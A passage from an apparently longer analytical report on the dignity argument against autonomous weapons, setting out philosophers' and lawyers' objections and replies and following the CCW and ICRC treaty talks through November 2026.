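By 2018 some people who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons also doubted the dignity argument. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, accepted that autonomous weapons compromise dignity, but thought that other weapons do too and that there is no agreement on what "dignity" means. To illustrate the second point, she cited the president of KAIST, a South Korean university, who promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey said the promise sounds good but leaves it unclear what other research the university would refuse. She found it more convincing to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and wanted campaigners to use several arguments together.

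This is advice about persuasion, and it does not refute any of Heyns's premises. Her preferred argument also does not apply to the conscript, whom the algorithm identified correctly. Heyns can accept that other weapons violate dignity, unless the soldier's missile violates it as much as an autonomous weapon does.

### What a human killer adds

Lim set out the argument in two premises: a machine that kills someone kills disrespectfully, and disrespectful killing is wrong. It follows that killing by machine is wrong, but the first premise assumes the point in dispute. A defender needs to name a capacity that soldiers have and machines lack, and explain why it makes a killing respectful.

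Heyns's argument seems to rest on emotion, since he wrote that a "bloodless" machine cannot fathom what it means to use force against a person. Lim replied that soldiers in the heat of battle seldom have time to feel the gravity of what they are doing, and that emotion can also lead them to kill the wrong people. He cited an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. Lim also saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have emotions.

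If the soldier in the test case is bored and fires without thinking, then by Lim's reasoning his strike is as disrespectful as the algorithm's. Heyns could agree, since this soldier has not deliberated either. But he would then have to accept that many ordinary battlefield killings are also arbitrary, and that banning autonomous weapons would prevent only some arbitrary killings. A defender of the dignity argument might add that an army can order a soldier to think and punish him if he does not. That is a good reason to leave the decision with soldiers, but it concerns accountability more than what the conscript is owed.

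Zając attacked the premise about arbitrary killing. He argued that a process that reliably reaches the decisions experts in IHL would reach must be sensitive to the factors that matter under IHL, so calling it arbitrary is contradictory. This is right if "arbitrary" means capricious, but Heyns and Asaro used the word in a legal sense, and Zając's argument does not show that they were wrong about the law.

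Zając also denied that the machine treats its target as an object. Armies attack people because they are threats, he wrote, and a law-abiding machine would have to offer them a chance to surrender, which nobody offers vermin. The machine could also take more risks to capture people instead of killing them. This is a good answer to Heyns's comparison with pests. It works less well for the sleeping conscript, because the law allows the enemy to kill him for his status, whatever he is doing. Zając also relies on the idea that the target is an aggressor, but the law of war gives the same permission to both sides, and the conscript may be defending his own country.

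Zając thought that only one dignity argument, the one about mercy, could stand on its own, and he judged it too weak to justify a ban. His example is Ulysses S. Grant, who declined to fire artillery on Confederate troops fleeing Richmond at the end of the American Civil War. Grant's men had to fight the same troops again over the following week. Zając argued that when soldiers on the just side spare an enemy who is still fighting, they usually shift the risk to their comrades. He gave more weight to the cases of child soldiers and of people forced to fight by threats to their families. But he thought that even in these cases commanders could give machines stricter rules of engagement, which would be easier to follow with no friendly lives at stake.

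This reckoning measures mercy by how many people live, but people must value mercy because somebody might see a reason to spare a particular man. Otherwise, a programmer could provide it by having the machine spare one lawful target in a thousand at random, and hardly anyone would think that this restored the conscript's dignity. Somebody might see such a reason when a soldier launches the missile, but not when an algorithm does. That difference is real, but the chance is small and the conscript has no right to it.

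### Heller, Schwarz and Renic on the imperfect soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, expanded doubts like Lim's into a general attack on critics of autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argued that these critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to negative emotions and reliably acts on his decisions. He wrote that decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat. He concluded that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever will.

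Heller also thought it misleading to say that the machine decides to kill, because people determine which kinds of target it will attack, even if they cannot know each one in advance. Older methods of fighting involve similar uncertainty, such as "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. On this account, the commander used the algorithm to kill the conscript, and using it added no further wrong.

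Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied that the objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on an ideal soldier. The laws of war were made by flawed people for flawed people, and a machine does not belong in that arrangement because it has no sense of vulnerability, the value of life or the horror of a violent death. A soldier who shoots without knowing who is there still understands what it is to kill somebody. Critics object that a machine now occupies a place where there used to be human judgement, and they can do so without believing that machines decide as people do.

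The reply succeeds against Heller's main charge. Even if the soldier in the test case is tired, biased and frightened, the difference that Schwarz and Renic describe remains. Heller's psychological evidence is about how often soldiers and machines would hit the wrong person, which the test case leaves out. It strengthens the case that autonomous weapons might save lives, but it does not weaken the claim about objects.

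His point about the commander is harder to answer. Heyns accepted that a programmer who loads one man's face into a weapon has chosen the target. If the commander instead enters a description that fits a thousand men, he has in some sense considered killing each of them, much as an artillery officer does when he shells a position. The disagreement is then about how general a decision can be and still count as a decision about a particular conscript. Schwarz and Renic insist that programming a category differs from deciding in the moment, but they do not say how specific a decision must be.

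Their own evidence complicates the contrast between humans and machines. They describe targeting systems in which people may approve "as many as 80 targets in an hour", or one every 45 seconds, and reasonably cite this as a sign of how automation degrades human judgement. But if the soldier in the test case works at that speed, he has no time to use his understanding of death, so it does the conscript no good, and his missile has little more thought behind it than the algorithm's. Heyns's demand that humans have a real power to intervene handles this case better than merely requiring a human to press the button.

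Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, closed the exchange by calling his position "unabashedly consequentialist". He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thought machines might meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If they could not reduce suffering, he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

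One of Heller's arguments bears on whether IHL requires human deliberation. He pointed out that most of its central rules depend on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, so soldiers can follow them without working out what an enemy is thinking. He allowed for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns, but the conscript in his barracks is not one of them. The argument weakens Asaro's reading of the law, and with it Heyns's premise about arbitrary killing. It does not refute the premise, since people may still be the only ones with the authority to apply even a rule that is easy to apply.

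Heller also complained that Schwarz and Renic never explain why machines that cannot grasp the value of life would make war more violent. A defender of dignity does not need to explain this, because the conscript dies whether the killer is a machine or a soldier. But Schwarz and Renic explain only how a machine differs from a soldier, not why the conscript is entitled to a killer who understands death. Lim had already pointed out this gap.

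### Consciousness and convention

Haiden tried to fill the gap by asking what the machine lacks. He imagined one that goes to great lengths to preserve human life, even if it is destroyed in the process. It would take more account of the conscript's life than an exhausted soldier might. Heyns would probably still object, in which case the problem cannot be a failure to weigh the value of life. Haiden suggested that the problem is the machine's lack of consciousness. Because it has no experiences, it cannot appreciate, as a person can, that the conscript has his own point of view.

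This states the intuition more precisely than Heyns did, but Haiden did not think it proves that such a killing must violate dignity. He thought the most promising argument was that sending non-conscious machines to kill conscious beings undermines norms that matter to us. Sparrow had made a similar argument in *Robots and respect* in 2016. He argued that the weapons fail to respect the humanity of our enemies, but that the strongest form of the argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, as Heller believes, then what respect requires is "essentially conventional".

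A wrong can depend on convention and still be serious. Saxon notes that under the rules of the International Criminal Court, the dead can be victims of outrages upon personal dignity, and that the court takes the victim's culture into account. Its judges have counted burying corpses in latrine pits as such an outrage. The dead feel nothing, and what counts as a decent burial varies by place, but the act still wrongs them. Killing the conscript with the algorithm's missile might wrong him in a similar way, if people regard a human decision as part of the respect they owe an enemy. That would support Heyns's claim that the killing wrongs its victim, but probably not the strict prohibition he wanted, because conventions change and most people would break a rule about burial to save forty lives.

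## The dignity argument in treaty talks, 2017 to November 2026

Most opponents of autonomous weapons in the CCW talks warned that the machines would hit civilians. In 2019 the political scientists Rosert and Sauer argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that opponents should not lead with this objection. Campaigners had won bans on landmines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they reused that argument against autonomous weapons. But the objection no longer holds if targeting software becomes able to make the distinction.

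Rosert and Sauer saw a second problem, which would remain even if the software never improved. An objection based on the danger to civilians implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill combatants, so states could answer it by using the weapons only where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a marked-off "kill box". They wanted campaigners to start with the dignity argument instead and insist that only humans may decide to kill, whoever the target is.

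Rosert and Sauer admitted that nobody agrees on what dignity means, but replied that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and international humanitarian law relies on both. This reply only partly works, because lawyers who argue about proportionality at least agree on what they are weighing, whereas critics of the dignity argument doubt that an accurate machine violates anything. Rosert and Sauer also cited polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. The polls don't show that dignity is the reason for this opposition.

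The forum was another obstacle. Rosert and Sauer conceded that dignity was not central in the CCW, which deals with international humanitarian law. In 2018 its group of governmental experts had drawn up ten guiding principles, five of them legal, and none mentioned dignity. Rosert and Sauer expected the CCW to fail, as it had with landmines and cluster munitions, and thought dignity would matter more once the issue moved to another forum.

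### Human rights bodies and campaigners

The Human Rights Committee took up part of Heyns's concern in General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life. The Committee said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop or operate them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

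The Committee's mention of compassion shows a concern beyond accuracy, and the words "in peace" cover policing, which the CCW does not. But the Committee set a condition rather than the prohibition Heyns wanted. A state could argue that its weapon meets the condition because it is accurate, and the Committee did not settle whether killing without human deliberation is arbitrary in itself. The African Commission's General Comment 3, which calls for meaningful human control, is closer to Heyns's position.

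Campaigners gave the argument a new name, "digital dehumanisation". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, summarises the idea on its website as "how technology reduces human value". Software turns people into data and uses the data to make decisions that harm them, with autonomous weapons as the extreme case. This keeps Heyns's point about zeros and ones but drops his claims about mercy and a good death. It also takes up his question of which decisions could still be denied to machines if they were allowed to decide to kill. The broader idea may win over people who care more about police databases than about missiles, but it also makes it harder to explain why states should ban autonomous weapons and only regulate the other technologies.

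### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on systems designed or used to target humans directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, within limits on time, area and scale.

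In 2021 the ICRC recommended the ban on targeting people for the first time. Its ethical reason was the need to safeguard humanity, and its legal reason was the protection IHL gives to civilians and to fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. A machine that reliably recognised a surrender would weaken the legal reason but not the ethical one.

The ICRC has since developed a more general legal argument, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, criticises in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because an autonomous weapon picks its target after it is switched on, the user must be satisfied when switching it on that every strike it might make will be lawful. This is realistic only if the mission is short and narrow.

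Sari objects that the law also requires an attacker to verify the particular target. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, and nobody can check that before the weapon has found the object. If the ICRC's premise were applied strictly, every autonomous weapon would therefore be unlawful, though the ICRC wants to ban only some. Sari concludes that machines may carry out part of the legal assessment. Heyns could accept this analysis and conclude the opposite, since he too held that a decision made in advance about hypothetical targets is not a decision about the person the weapon eventually hits.

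This legal argument applies to tanks as much as to people, so it does not explain why the ICRC treats people differently. The ethical reason must explain the difference, so the ban on targeting people is closer to the dignity argument than anything else in the major treaty proposals.

The ICRC's rule still differs from Heyns's test because it depends on what the weapon targets rather than on how much control humans keep. Heyns might have accepted a sentry gun that selects and shoots intruders by itself, provided that a guard was watching and had enough time to stop it. The ICRC's ban would presumably cover that gun. A weapon that hunts tanks for an afternoon could satisfy the ICRC's rule, even though it would kill the crews without anyone having thought about them. The rule may also fail to protect the conscript asleep in his barracks, because a barracks is a military object by nature. Its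 one clear advantage is that an inspector can more easily find out what a weapon is built to recognise than how carefully its operators think.

### The text of September 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the CCW's experts met formally for 30 days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch to work on "elements of an instrument". Their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law, "in particular IHL". Under the draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft does not contain the words "dignity" or "human rights". Its closest language is an old formula from the law of war that places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the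 dictates of public conscience".

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text requires human control and judgement but omits the ethical considerations and narrows the legal standard to IHL. In den Bosch's own summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, similarly describes control and judgement as serving to ensure compliance with the law "applicable in armed conflict". At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

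The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records one deletion, on 3 September, when in den Bosch removed a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

The fullest account of what remained is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. According to the report, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States should also suitably limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine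 too much. Rosert and Sauer had feared that an objection based on civilians would lead to restrictions on where and how armies use the weapons, and much of this resembles that outcome.

The experts also had to say when a machine, rather than a person, has chosen the target. Their definition excludes weapons when the people behind an attack have set the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded just before the adoption how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets". An officer who has identified a particular enemy formation has chosen the targets, but if the officer enters only a category and the weapon selects which members of it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

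This definition settles how specific a decision must be to count as a human decision about a target, which Heller's exchange with Schwarz and Renic had left open. The choice is human if a commander picks out the conscript's barracks and sets the time of the attack, but not if the commander enters "barracks" and the weapon finds one. The definition only determines which weapons the text covers, and a weapon that meets it may still be lawful.

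The text probably would not bar an accurate, fully autonomous weapon for Heyns's reason, dignity. The December draft banned the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the final version merely confirms IHL's general principles. The demand for command, limits and an off switch would discourage a weapon that nobody controls at all. But the text treats human control as a means of complying with IHL, so the case for control weakens as machines get better at complying by themselves. Türkiye put on record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase.

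The clause about a human assessing legal obligations could have given the dignity argument more support. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, says the version in the June 2026 draft could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must personally make it. The second reading is close to Asaro's view of the law. Sari rejects it because it would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the drafters almost certainly did not want.

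The experts' wording also moved away from Heyns's. He and the African Commission had written of "meaningful" human control, but a side event during the September session was titled "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The ICRC kept the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the November conference that called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

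### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. In one week of talks in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The UN General Assembly had previously asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A government can want negotiations because it fears accidents or an arms race, without accepting that death by machine violates dignity.

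The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Midway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of that year's meetings.

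The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, and officials have said the country may have to build them if its competitors do.

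Russia had taken a similar position in September, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, and it too claimed that the weapons could reduce harm. Both governments were in effect repeating Arkin's argument for the robots. Heyns had designed the dignity argument to hold even if Arkin is right, but the text under negotiation contained little that diplomats could use to support it.

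The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with what Ziegler (2026) called a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots saw the outcome as the lowest common denominator and the ICRC saw it as a missed opportunity. 日本時事新聞 reports that the members gave the experts two more years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The decision avoids the word "negotiate", but it goes further than the previous mandate, under which the experts could only collect elements for such an instrument.

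The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report in 2028. They are also to recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The ICRC still wants its proposed ban on targeting people included, but the experts work by consensus, so any state can block it.
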